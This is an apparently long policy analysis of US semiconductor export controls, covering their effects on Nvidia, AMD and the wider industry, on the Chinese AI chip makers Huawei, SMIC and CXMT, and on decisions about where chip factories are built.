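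Full decoupling is a hypothetical case in ITIF's report, and it goes far beyond the present controls. In the mildest of the report's four scenarios, BIS lists certain Chinese companies, and the industry loses 10% of its Chinese sales, or $7.7 billion a year, and cuts research spending by over $1 billion. ITIF concludes that the government should keep semiconductor export controls "to a minimum". It has long taken this position. Its *How Stringent Export Controls on Emerging Technologies Would Harm the U.S. Economy* (2019) forecast that new controls could cost American companies between $14.1 billion and $56.3 billion in exports over five years.

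Supporters of controls accept that companies lose profits. CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?*, a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, an economist on the New York study, concedes this but argues that what matters is how American companies stand relative to foreign competitors. On this view, a lost sale does little harm if nobody else can make it either. That condition is also crucial in the ITIF model, where American companies fall behind only when foreign ones take their place.

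### Why the studies seem to disagree

| Study | What it covers | Period | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosignani and colleagues | American suppliers in many industries | 2007–2022 | similar exporters to China | revenue down 8.6% |
| CSIS | 30 chip companies | 2017–2024 | chip companies not affected | research up 68%, against 27% |
| ITIF | the whole American chip industry | simulation based on 2024 | the same industry with its Chinese sales | revenue down $77 billion |
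| Bonnet and colleagues | American chip exports to China | 2017–2024 | other products and other destinations | exports down 21–36% |

The results are mostly compatible. If a company was about to double its revenue from $10 billion to $20 billion and export controls cut the higher figure by 8.6%, it would earn $18.3 billion. The controls would have harmed it, but it could still spend far more on research than before.

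The studies also cover different periods. Most of the listings in the New York study came before the AI boom, when a supplier that lost a Chinese customer was often left with unsold goods. Schumacher studies the two years after the 2022 controls, which were among the best the industry had ever had. He also compares chip companies with one another, whereas the New York economists compare each supplier with other exporters to China in its own industry, which removes more of the difference in market conditions.

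Of the four, the New York study gives the best evidence that controls reduce a supplier's revenue. None of them reliably estimates the effect on research at AI chip companies.

### Nvidia's sales in China

Nvidia has had more to lose from the AI chip controls than any other company. Its annual reports show how its business changed after the controls began. Nvidia's financial years end in January, and its figures for China include Hong Kong and are based on customers' billing addresses.

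| Financial year | Total revenue | Revenue from China | China's share | Research and development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $26.9 billion | $7.1 billion | 26% | $5.3 billion |
| 2023 | $27.0 billion | $5.8 billion | 21% | $7.3 billion |
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $10.3 billion | 17% | $8.7 billion |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $17.1 billion | 13% | $12.9 billion |

China's share of Nvidia's revenue halved because sales elsewhere grew faster. Nvidia's sales in China still roughly tripled between the 2023 and 2025 financial years. It kept selling gaming cards there and designed weaker AI chips that stayed within the limits.

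On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20, one of those weaker chips, to China. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter and could not deliver another $2.5 billion worth. It took a $4.5 billion charge, about 10% of that quarter's revenue, for stock it could no longer sell and supplies it had promised to buy. It expected to lose a further $8 billion of H20 sales in the following quarter, more than the entire American industry would lose in a year under ITIF's mildest scenario.

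Nvidia took the charge because a chipmaker cannot always sell chips barred from China to other customers, as the simple theory of destination controls assumes it can. Nvidia had built the H20 for China, and customers elsewhere preferred its better chips. It reused some of the materials and later sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, but much of the rest had taken up memory and factory time that could have gone into other products. Several months' notice of the rule would have reduced this waste.

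The restriction did not last. In June 2025 the United States and China agreed to ease their trade dispute, and CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes licensed H20 sales as part of the US concession in exchange for rare-earth licences. In August, US officials said they expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue from those sales. Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not yet published a regulation to put this into effect.

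A payment of that kind hurts a seller much less than a ban. If a chip sells for $100 and costs $40 to make, paying 15% of the sale price lowers the profit from $60 to $45, while a ban removes all of it. Nvidia would lose an even smaller share of its profit on chips it had already written off, because it had nothing more to spend on making them.

Even so, the sales hardly resumed. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, so a 15% share would have come to $7.5 million at most. Colette Kress, its finance chief, blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China. Chinese authorities had discouraged companies from buying the chip. Beijing has also restricted imports of the H200, which Washington has approved for sale, to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Scowcroft. American controls therefore do not explain all of Nvidia's losses in China, and lifting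 them would not bring back all of the sales.

Without those sales, Nvidia's revenue still rose from $57.0 billion in the quarter to October 2025 to $115.8 billion a year later. It expects about $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, with no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to Open Magazine's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles To $115.8 Billion In Q3* (2026). If China had supplied 13% of revenue in the latest quarter, on top of all the other sales, Nvidia's revenue would have been about $17 billion higher. But Nvidia was already selling everything it could get made, so most of that $17 billion would have replaced other sales.

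Nvidia's research spending has grown too. Its operating expenses were $9.2 billion in the latest quarter, 57% higher than a year earlier. Research made up about four-fifths of these expenses in the 2025 financial year. If that share hasn't changed, Nvidia spent around $7 billion on research in three months, more than in the whole of the 2022 financial year.

Nvidia clearly has enough cash to fund that research. In the same quarter, it paid shareholders $28.1 billion through dividends and share buybacks, three times its operating expenses. If losing the Chinese market has reduced its research, it is because some projects no longer looked worthwhile without buyers there.

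Smaller chipmakers have less profit to absorb such charges. AMD took a charge of about $800 million in the second quarter of 2025, when its MI308 chip came under the same licence requirement as Nvidia's H20. The charge was about 10% of AMD's quarterly revenue, a similar share to Nvidia's. Nvidia still made an operating profit of more than $21 billion in the quarter it took its charge, but AMD made an operating loss of $134 million. Even so, AMD spent more on research than it had a year earlier.

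## Do controls speed up rival chip industries?

When the United States blocks sales of a product to China, some Chinese buyers will pay a local company to make it. Korean memory makers gained in a similar way from the 1986 agreement. If export controls now do the same for Huawei, American chipmakers could lose their Chinese customers first and customers in other countries later. Good evidence shows that controls push Chinese companies to do more research. Whether they lead to competitive AI chips is much less certain, because the United States also restricts the machines and memory used to make those chips.

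### What happened after the 2007 China Rule

The best study of cause and effect concerns an older and milder rule, the China Military Catch-All Rule (China Rule), which BIS issued in June 2007. It required American exporters of certain goods with both civilian and military uses to get a licence if they knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer would put the goods to military use. Many exporters could not tell how a buyer would use the goods, so they avoided doubtful sales.

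A draft of the rule covered 77 categories of physical goods. After exporters objected, BIS reviewed each one's military value, how much of it the United States exported and whether other countries sold it, and dropped 18 categories. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared changes at Chinese companies that had imported any of the remaining 59 categories before 2007 with changes at those that had imported dropped goods but no controlled ones. Their data run from 2000 to 2013 and combine customs records, company accounts and patents.

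| Outcome | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Importers' purchases of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Importers' purchases of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Importers' research spending | +49.1% |
| Importers' patent applications | +41.3% |
| Importers' patent applications related to controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Domestic suppliers' patent applications related to controlled goods | +361% |

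The importers could not make up for the lost American goods by buying elsewhere, and they did more research. Their patenting rose soon after the rule and stayed higher for at least six years. Copying does not seem to explain the increase, because the number of patents that Chinese examiners later granted also rose, and since 2008 Chinese law has not allowed patents on technology already known abroad.

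The 361% increase is small in absolute terms because domestic suppliers had filed very few such patents before the rule. It comes to 0.07 more applications a year per supplier, or about 90 a year for all 1,321 suppliers in the affected group. Liu and colleagues also had to identify the suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, seven years after the rule. A company that invented a substitute and then won an importer as a customer would therefore look like an existing supplier that had become more innovative.

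The results for importers are more robust. When the researchers matched each affected importer with a similar unaffected one, the increases in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

China had already adopted a science plan in 2006 that included large projects to make the country self-sufficient in semiconductors, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. Electrical machinery, the customs heading that includes semiconductors, was one of the two largest groups among the controlled goods but not among the dropped ones. Some of the extra research may therefore have come from the plan rather than the American rule.

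More patents also don't mean more or better products. A patent records an idea, but it isn't evidence that a factory can make the product in volume at a competitive cost, or that customers would choose it over the import. The affected importers' sales fell by 3.4% relative to the comparison group, so their extra research did not make up for the lost imports in those years. Liu and colleagues leave open whether that research raised productivity later.

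Evidence on more recent restrictions is mixed. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares technologies under American restrictions with unrestricted ones, and links the restrictions to fewer patent filings abroad by Chinese companies. Its explanation is that companies targeting the American market had less reason to innovate once that market shrank. This is compatible with the 2007 study, which counted filings in China, because a company that gives up on foreign customers may file fewer patents abroad while working harder on products for its home market.

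### Rare earths, with the roles reversed

China itself restricted exports in July 2010, when it cut its export quota for rare earths by 72%. Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, batteries and catalysts, and China mined 98% of the world's supply. Prices rose by a factor of 10 to 45, depending on the metal. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) found that foreign manufacturers responded much as the Chinese importers had after 2007.

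The researchers rated each industry's exposure by how much rare earth it needed and how hard the metals were to replace. They used a language model to identify patents for using the metals more efficiently or doing without them. Outside China, industries with one standard deviation more exposure had 7.4% more rare-earth patents after China cut its exports. General Motors, for example, patented a way of coating magnet powder that needs less dysprosium, and Toyota patented an exhaust catalyst without cerium. The more exposed industries outside China also increased their exports faster than other industries.

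Alfaro and colleagues found no clear increase in patents by Chinese manufacturers, which could still buy rare earths cheaply. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the one abroad.

In a column on the study, *When supply shocks to essential inputs spur innovation*, Alfaro and colleagues point to Nvidia executives' argument that chip controls have prompted a similar response in China. But their evidence is mainly about companies that learn to use less of a scarce material. The equivalent in AI is a developer who gets more work out of each chip, not a new company that makes chips as good as Nvidia's.

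Rival suppliers of rare earths grew slowly. One reason may be that China dropped the 2010 quotas in 2015, after a World Trade Organization ruling, so investors had less reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. China still does more than 90% of the processing that follows mining, and in 2025 it used new export restrictions to pressure the United States.

### Chinese AI chips in 2026

Chinese chipmakers now supply much of their home market. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports estimates by the research firm IDC for the first half of the year. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 34% of the total and 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28%, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Jensen Huang told the Associated Press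 that Nvidia had about 95% before the controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026).

On these figures, Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier and Huawei shipped up to 270,000 more, so Huawei made up for at most about half of Nvidia's decline. Nvidia's total is hard to reconcile with its own accounts, which show very few H200 sales to China. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). The total may include weaker chips, or chips that reached China without a licence.

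Huawei puts its share higher. In September its chairman, Eric Xu, claimed that its Ascend chips had overtaken Nvidia's in China, according to 凤凰网's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). IDC's figures stop in June, so both could be right. Xu also acknowledged limited supplies of the Ascend 950PR, Huawei's newest chip for running models. Nvidia's chips still dominate the training of the most advanced models, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026).

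Huawei's AI chip business is growing fast but is still much smaller than Nvidia's. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts Huawei's expected revenue from AI chips at about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Nvidia takes in $12 billion in less than ten days at its latest rate of sales.

Huawei's chips are also much weaker than Nvidia's. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in December 2025, compares the two companies' published plans. The best American chips had about five times the processing power of Huawei's best, and he expected the gap to reach seventeen times by the second half of 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950 series, planned for 2026, had less processing power on paper than its existing 910C. Its first chip with better specifications than Nvidia's H200, which dates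 from 2024, will be the Ascend 960. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) confirms that the 960 is due in 2027.

Multiplying the number of chips by their performance gives a better measure of output than counting chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that its chips will remain three to four years behind until 2030. McGuire's central forecast was under 3%, based on Huawei making a million AI chips in 2026, which is close to the pace in IDC's figures. In Senate testimony, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, put Huawei's output lower still, at 1–2% of American output (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). McGuire and Feith both want strict controls, but Epoch AI's estimate is not far from theirs.

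### Why Huawei cannot make more and better chips

Huawei's main problem is manufacturing, and American controls cover that too. In July 2019 the United States persuaded the Dutch government to cancel a licence for ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to SMIC. McGuire wrote in 2025 that SMIC could not get past the 7-nanometre generation of chipmaking without such machines. Later generations fit more transistors into the same area, so a chip can do more work with the same electricity. Nvidia last used the 7-nanometre generation for the A100, released in 2020.

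SMIC can make older-generation chips in large numbers. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of Ascend processors. It also had a stock of foreign-made processors. According to McGuire, TSMC made nearly three million for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls.

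High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or bought from smugglers. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory in volume by late November 2026. Huawei sells chips with its own brand of this memory but has not named the manufacturer.

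China's largest memory maker, CXMT, expected to begin limited production of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200, by the end of the year. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that CXMT's yield, the share of chips that work properly, is only 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At a yield of 25%, each working chip uses 2.8 times as much silicon as at 70%. In tests, CXMT's memory also performed more like the previous generation.

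CXMT is going ahead because Chinese AI chipmakers are so short of memory that they may pay several times the normal price for it through unofficial channels. In September, Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller companies raised the prices of their AI chips by 20–50%.

### Would China have done this anyway?

Huang argues that the controls forced Nvidia to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei. His argument is most plausible for the chips themselves. A Chinese cloud company that could freely buy Nvidia's chips would have little reason to choose a weaker chip with unfamiliar software. When it can't buy them, it pays Huawei, reports faults and rewrites its programs for Ascend, all of which help Huawei improve its next chip. Smuggling reduces Huawei's protection from Nvidia, though. Feith cites a central estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2025.

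Even the fear of controls can help local suppliers. In 2019 YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory, began a campaign to remove American technology from its factories. More than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, worked on it full time. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, but the year before, the United States had cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from American chips.

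In the CSIS paper, Gregory Allen accepts that the controls made Chinese leaders and companies keener to replace American technology, but he argues that this doesn't mean the controls sped up its replacement. China had wanted self-sufficiency for years before the controls. Its 2015 roadmap called for Chinese suppliers to provide half of the equipment for some older types of chip by 2020, and for a Chinese extreme ultraviolet machine by 2030. Naura, a leading Chinese equipment maker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the broad controls.

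Allen also points to solar panels and electric cars. China came to dominate solar manufacturing without American controls on the equipment, and in electric cars Tesla helped train the suppliers and workers that its Chinese competitors now use. These cases show that China can build a leading industry without being shut out of foreign technology, but not what difference controls make to an industry that China already wants to build.

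His figures on equipment are more directly relevant. CSIS calculated that Chinese companies supplied 9.6% of the chipmaking equipment bought in China in 2023, while Bernstein put their share at 15%. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese equipment makers grew very quickly before and after the American controls, but somewhat more slowly after 2021.

Allen's explanation is that early controls increased China's determination without making foreign help much harder to get, whereas the 2022 controls cut off American parts and expertise. Another explanation he offers is that Chinese fabs were stockpiling foreign machines and so bought fewer domestic ones. He says the data are not enough to tell which is right. Growth rates also tend to fall as companies get larger, with or without controls. The figures leave out Huawei's equipment businesses and SMEE, China's leading maker of lithography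 machines, which do not publish their research spending.

Others think Chinese equipment makers have since advanced much further. An essay in American Affairs (2026) argues that the era of Chinese ascendancy in chipmaking equipment "has arrived" and will dramatically affect the global industry by the end of the decade. Even if that is true, Chinese fabs have not yet used that equipment to make AI chips that come close to Nvidia's.

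### Beijing's own restrictions

Chinese companies now need Beijing's approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington permits, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026). Beijing kept limiting imports after Washington approved the H200, although McGuire had thought in 2025 that Beijing was almost certainly refusing the weaker H20 as a negotiating tactic to win access to better chips.

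The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects Beijing to reserve part of the market for Chinese chips whatever the United States does. It also argues that Chinese factories cannot meet domestic demand, so American chips would add to Huawei's output rather than replace it. The second argument is convincing while memory is so scarce, but it would be less so if CXMT solved its problems and Huawei had chips left to sell.

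Beijing's behaviour suggests that lifting American controls would not restore Nvidia's old position, but it does not show whether Beijing would have gone so far if the controls had never existed. The Associated Press reports that Beijing had switched to encouraging domestic chips by the time President Trump agreed to H200 sales. The controls may have helped start a policy that would now continue without them.

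Part of the disagreement comes from treating the controls as a single policy. A ban on Nvidia's chips increases demand for Huawei's, but controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many Huawei can make, so the extra demand mostly raises prices. The price increases of September 2026 fit this pattern, though Chinese chipmakers' memory costs were also rising. Huawei probably gains revenue and experience from the chip ban but cannot make full use of either until it has better machines and more memory.

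By this reasoning, the policy most helpful to Huawei would ban sales of finished chips to China but let China buy the equipment to make its own. Actual policy has partly worked this way. Bonnet and colleagues found that other countries' equipment exports to China rose by two-thirds after the 2022 controls. Feith told senators that equipment controls "remain loose" and urged Congress to press Japan and the Netherlands to tighten theirs.

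### Data that could settle the dispute

The most useful study would apply the 2007 study's design to chipmaking equipment. Researchers would need Chinese companies' share of sales for each type of machine, from several years before October 2022 to several years after. If controls speed up replacement, the Chinese share should rise faster for controlled machines than for similar uncontrolled ones. Finding similar machines would be hard because governments control the most advanced ones, and Chinese companies would have made slow progress on those even without controls.

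Researchers could test the argument about a protected market with cloud companies' order records. If Chinese companies ordered more Ascend chips when the H20 went off sale in April 2025 and cancelled some when it returned that summer, Huawei was gaining customers because of American controls. If their orders hardly changed, the companies were probably following government instructions or buying every chip they could get. Researchers would need to check the first weeks after the H20's return, before official discouragement affected purchases.

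Patent records could show whether Chinese inventors now depend less on American science. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) matches scientific phrases in Chinese patents with the research papers that contain them and counts how many of those papers came from each country. Tracing citations to American research, by contrast, works for only about 1% of Chinese patents. If reliance on American science fell faster in chip technologies than in others after 2018 or 2022, that would support the view that controls speed up self-reliance.

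The most important production figure is the number of working AI chips that Chinese fabs make with Chinese memory. Shipment counts like IDC's can include chips that use TSMC-made processors or smuggled memory, which don't reflect progress in Chinese manufacturing. Quarterly yields at SMIC and CXMT would be even more useful, because researchers could compare them with yields at TSMC and SK Hynix at the same stage of each technology. That would show whether Chinese factories are improving faster or more slowly under the controls than foreign ones did without them.

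## Do chip factories move to escape regulation?

There is little evidence that regulation has driven fabs from one country to another, though it slows construction and sometimes decides which part of a country gets a fab. US controls have encouraged Chinese companies to build fabs at home, but this is separate from the worry that established chipmakers such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel will move production to countries with lighter rules. Scansen (2021), in *(Re)Shoring Up Semiconductor Manufacturing*, calls it "blatantly obvious" that manufacturing left the United States for cheap labour and less regulation. He is right about labour, at least for assembly work.

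Whether chip makers can escape a rule by building elsewhere depends largely on what it covers. They can avoid a limit on factory emissions this way, but a rule about the chips themselves is harder to avoid, because a government can apply it to imports or, as the United States does, to sales between foreign countries.

### What a new fab costs and how long it takes

A factory for the most advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars. TSMC is investing another $100 billion in four more Arizona facilities, or about $25 billion each, according to Digital Citizen's *TSMC Says US Chip Fabs Cost Up to Five Times More*.

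*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a paper from a Georgetown University research centre, measured construction times for about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. On average, fabs took 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production, not counting earlier work on permits. Japan was fastest at 584 days, the Americas took 736, and Southeast Asia was slowest at 781. American construction slowed from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. Between those decades, the number of new American projects fell from 55 to 22, while the number in China rose from 14 to 95.

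Designing, permitting and building a very large fab takes about 20 months in Taiwan, 34 in Europe and 38 in the United States, according to figures from Exyte, a company that builds fabs, reported by Semiconductor Digest. TrendForce gives a figure of 23 months for Singapore and Malaysia, and attributes the Western delays to slow permits and limits on round-the-clock building. The first fab on a new site can take longer. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

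A chipmaker that moves also loses some of its production experience. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023) explains that fabs are expensive to start up and that staff improve production through experience, so chipmakers usually put new fabs beside old ones. TSMC built its most advanced lines next to its existing fabs in Taiwan for this reason. New fabs have a lead time of two to four years, so no chipmaker can relocate in response to rules that change as often as those on Nvidia's H20.

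### What decides where a fab goes

A fab needs a large site, engineers, nearby suppliers, reliable power and, by some estimates, about five million gallons of water a day. A power failure in Texas in February 2021 shut several chip factories for weeks and cost Samsung more than $270 million. VerWey also lists low earthquake risk, but Taiwan and Japan have frequent earthquakes and many fabs, so companies can solve some of these problems with engineering.

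Many places meet these needs, so cost helps decide between them. McKinsey Global Institute's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* models a fab that makes 400,000 wafers of 28-nanometre chips a year, a much older type than AI chips. It compares costs before subsidies in Taiwan, the cheapest of the Western and Taiwanese sites, with those in the United States and Germany.

| Cost | Share of the extra cost in the United States | Share of the extra cost in Germany |
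|---|---|---|
| Labour | about 50% | more than 35% |
| Construction | 30–40% | 30–40% |
| Energy and utilities | none, because American power is cheaper | about 10% |
| Equipment and materials | little | little |

Labour explains the largest part of the gap in wafer costs between the United States and Taiwan because wages and productivity differ so much, even though it makes up less than 10% of the cost in Taiwan. Equipment and materials make up 60% of the cost there, but a few global suppliers sell them at similar prices everywhere, so they explain less of the gap.

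In these figures, the cost of regulation falls mainly under construction. Excluding equipment, a fab costs at least twice as much to build in Europe or the United States as in Taiwan. McKinsey Global Institute attributes this largely to longer working hours in Asia and to stricter Western regulation, which can require more expensive designs. Permits add a few months but matter less, because companies can obtain some of them during construction.

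If regulation caused half of the construction gap, it would explain 15–20% of the total extra cost. Higher wages explain over a third of the total extra cost in the United States and about a fifth in Germany. By this rough measure, regulation matters much less than wages in the United States but could matter almost as much in Germany.

Estimates of the total cost gap between American and Taiwanese chip production vary widely. Hutcheson (2025), in *US/Taiwan cost differences, Trump's Tariff Day impact*, estimates that a wafer costs less than 10% more to make in the United States than in Taiwan, while his own firm's pricing model gives an American cost more than double the Taiwanese one. The lower estimate is for two hypothetical fabs of the same size and age with identical equipment. Actual American fabs are often newer, and TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* (2025) notes that some of the highest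 published estimates are for a first fab on a new site with an untrained workforce.

TSMC says that a fab's building costs four to five times as much to construct in the United States as in Taiwan, whereas Exyte says about twice as much. If the building accounts for 30% of the cost of a Taiwanese fab and equipment for the rest, an American fab would cost 30% more in total by Exyte's estimate and 90–120% more by TSMC's. TSMC may be including the costs of starting in a new country. It also has a reason to stress how expensive American fabs are, since it negotiates with customers over prices and with the US government over support.

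### What subsidies have changed

A large subsidy can outweigh all of these differences. Germany is paying about half the cost of a fab that TSMC and three European companies are building in Dresden. In McKinsey Global Institute's model, support on that scale lowers the cost of a German wafer from about $4,000 to $3,000, close to the Taiwanese level. Construction accounts for only $300–400 of the roughly $1,000 gap between Germany and Taiwan, and regulation accounts for only part of that construction share.

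According to Steinfeld's *CHIPS, China and Choke Points*, the US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for the domestic chip industry. TSMC received a $6.6 billion grant for Arizona, where its first fab is now making advanced chips. McKinsey Global Institute forecasts that chip investment in the Americas will grow by 12% a year through 2029, twice the world average, and that the region will then overtake China as the largest destination. Subsidies are only one reason companies build in the US. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab two years before the act passed, American customers want local supply, and the threat of chip tariffs gives companies another reason to build there.

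Subsidies have also failed to get some fabs built. Germany offered Intel about €10 billion for a site in Magdeburg, but Intel cancelled the project in July 2025. Earlier that year, it had postponed the opening of its first Ohio fab to 2030 or 2031, despite a CHIPS Act grant. Its chief executive said the company had invested too much, too soon, without enough demand. Environmental rules were not the main problem in either place.

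The CHIPS Act nearly created a regulatory delay, because federal money can trigger a review under the National Environmental Policy Act. VerWey reports that such reviews took an average of 4.5 years for projects of all kinds between 2010 and 2018. In October 2024, President Biden signed a law that exempted fabs with CHIPS Act funding from these reviews (MacGillivray, *When Green and Growth Compete*).

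### Choices within one country

Regulation has more influence when a company chooses between sites in the same country, where wages, taxes and suppliers differ less. In 2022 Intel chose Ohio for a new campus instead of Oregon, its largest base. *Oregon loses out on new semiconductor manufacturing campus* (Van Wing, 2022) lists Oregon's strict land-use laws among the biggest barriers to expansion there. Intel wanted 2,000 acres in Ohio, while its main Oregon manufacturing campus has 530 and is nearly full, according to Bend Bulletin's *Intel’s ‘mega fab’ in Ohio rings alarm bells in Oregon*. Intel also praised Ohio State University's engineering school.

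An earlier case in Oregon is the clearest example of a rule that could have moved production. Under ordinary air-quality rules, Intel needed approval for many of the frequent changes it made to its fab in Aloha. Regulators gave it a flexible permit that capped total emissions and let it make changes under the cap without approval. Intel made 150–200 changes this way and saved hundreds of working days. Its representatives said that without the permit it would probably have sent investment to other states, Ireland or Israel.

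Companies have an incentive to threaten to leave, so Intel's threat doesn't prove that it would have left. But the flexible permit removed the delays and kept the limit on pollution, which suggests that how quickly a chipmaker gets approval can matter more to it than how strict the rules are.

### American assembly work moves to Asia

The first large move abroad involved assembly, not fabs. After a fab makes a wafer, workers cut it into chips, attach wires and seal each chip in a package. In the 1960s people did most of this by hand, and labour was a large part of the cost. Fairchild, a leading Silicon Valley chipmaker, opened an assembly plant in Hong Kong in 1963. Chris Miller's history *Chip War* (2022) puts wages there at about 25 cents an hour, a tenth of the American average.

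Two US tariff provisions, items 806.30 and 807.00, made the move cheaper. Under item 807.00, a company that assembled American-made components abroad paid no duty on the value of those components when it imported the product. Item 806.30 gave similar relief for metal goods that companies sent abroad for processing and then finished in the United States.

Suppose an assembled chip was worth $1 on its return, including 60 cents of American-made silicon, and the tariff was 6%. The importer paid the tariff only on the other 40 cents, which reduced it from 6 cents to 2.4 cents and saved 3.6 cents. If assembly labour would have cost 30 cents at American wages, paying a tenth of those wages saved 27 cents. In this illustration, the tariff relief helped, but cheap labour was the main attraction.

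The relief also gave companies a reason to keep their fabs in the United States, because it covered only American-made components. For years, many companies made wafers at home, flew them to Asia for assembly and flew the chips back.

The Pacific Studies Center, a California research group that has followed the industry since the early 1970s, likewise says that companies put each stage of production where costs were lowest. Labour law may also have influenced where they went, since managers liked places with weak unions. There is little sign that companies moved assembly to escape environmental rules, which were still lax in California when the first plants opened in Asia.

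### Groundwater contamination in Silicon Valley

Silicon Valley's chip factories used over 500,000 gallons of solvents and about 2 million gallons of acid in 1980, even though chipmakers presented themselves as a clean industry. According to Lécuyer's *From Clean Rooms to Dirty Water* (2017), Fairchild discovered in late 1981 that an underground waste tank in San Jose had leaked more than 55,000 gallons of solvents, some of which had reached a drinking-water well. Residents began to ask whether the water had caused miscarriages and birth defects, and searches soon found about 150 sources of contamination across the valley.

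A 1939 fire code had helped cause the problem by requiring companies to bury solvent tanks, which made leaks hard to see. In 1983 local cities adopted rules requiring companies to monitor for leaks and give new tanks a second barrier, and California passed a similar law in 1984. The federal Environmental Protection Agency eventually added 29 sites in the valley to its Superfund list of places most in need of clean-up.

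Silicon Valley later lost its large fabs, but these rules don't explain Intel's early expansion elsewhere. Intel had decided to expand outside California by 1974, seven years before the Fairchild leak came to light. It opened its fab in Aloha, Oregon, in 1976, attracted by cheap land, power, water and construction, according to the Oregon Encyclopedia.

In December 1989 Intel announced that it would phase out its last chip plant in Silicon Valley. The Los Angeles Times article *Intel Closing Silicon Valley Plant* reported that the plant was outmoded and that Intel gave high housing costs as one reason for moving production to Arizona, New Mexico and Oregon, which had the same federal pollution laws. A line for developing new processes stayed open until 2008. The blog post *"Silicon" Valley gone after 50 years* (2008) lists regulation among the reasons for that closure, along with housing,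 salaries, water and energy.

The clean-up was expensive, but it cost less than a new fab. Lécuyer cites an estimate that companies in the valley spent $70 million on stopping leaks and starting to clean up between January 1982 and July 1984. In 1989, Intel's planned Irish plant alone was expected to cost $400 million. A company that moved would also still have to pay for the clean-up, because it remained responsible for solvents it had already spilled. Only the cost of meeting the new rules at future plants gave it a reason to leave, and chipmakers were already using the safety practices they had developed in California at their plants elsewhere.

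*Changing Geographical Patterns of Electronic Components Activity* (Sherwood-Call, 1992), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco study, found little evidence that the industry was leaving its early American centres for cheaper parts of the country between 1977 and 1987. American companies' share of world chip production did fall, from 65% in 1977 to 40% in 1990. But that share includes chips American companies made abroad, so the fall mostly reflects sales lost to Japanese and other competitors rather than American factories moving abroad.

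Some people still give regulation more weight. In *Exodus*, the California Policy Center, which campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, cites experts who consider manufacturing in California too politically difficult and expensive. Environmental and workers' advocates, who take the opposite side on regulation, told Tenenbaum in *Short-Circuiting Environmental Protections* that laxer rules helped draw chipmaking to Asia, along with lower taxes and growing local demand.

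The Pacific Studies Center attributes the departures from California to the rising cost of living and the higher wages that came with it. The center worked with residents on the contamination and had no reason to play down the effect of pollution rules. The dates and Intel's choice of other American states support its explanation, though regulation probably did make California somewhat less attractive for new fabs.

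### The founding of TSMC

TSMC began in Taiwan in 1987 as part of a government plan to build a chip industry, not as a company leaving another country to escape its rules. In the 1970s a state research institute, ITRI, had licensed chipmaking technology from the American company RCA and sent engineers there for training. ITRI then ran a pilot fab and leased it to TSMC as the company's first factory. The government supplied about 48% of TSMC's starting capital and the Dutch company Philips about 28%. Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments before coming to run ITRI, led the new company.

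TSMC set up in Hsinchu Science Park, where the government offered land, tax breaks and a location near two universities. CSIS's *The Role of Industrial Clusters in Reshoring Semiconductor Manufacturing* lists Hsinchu among the successful modern clusters.

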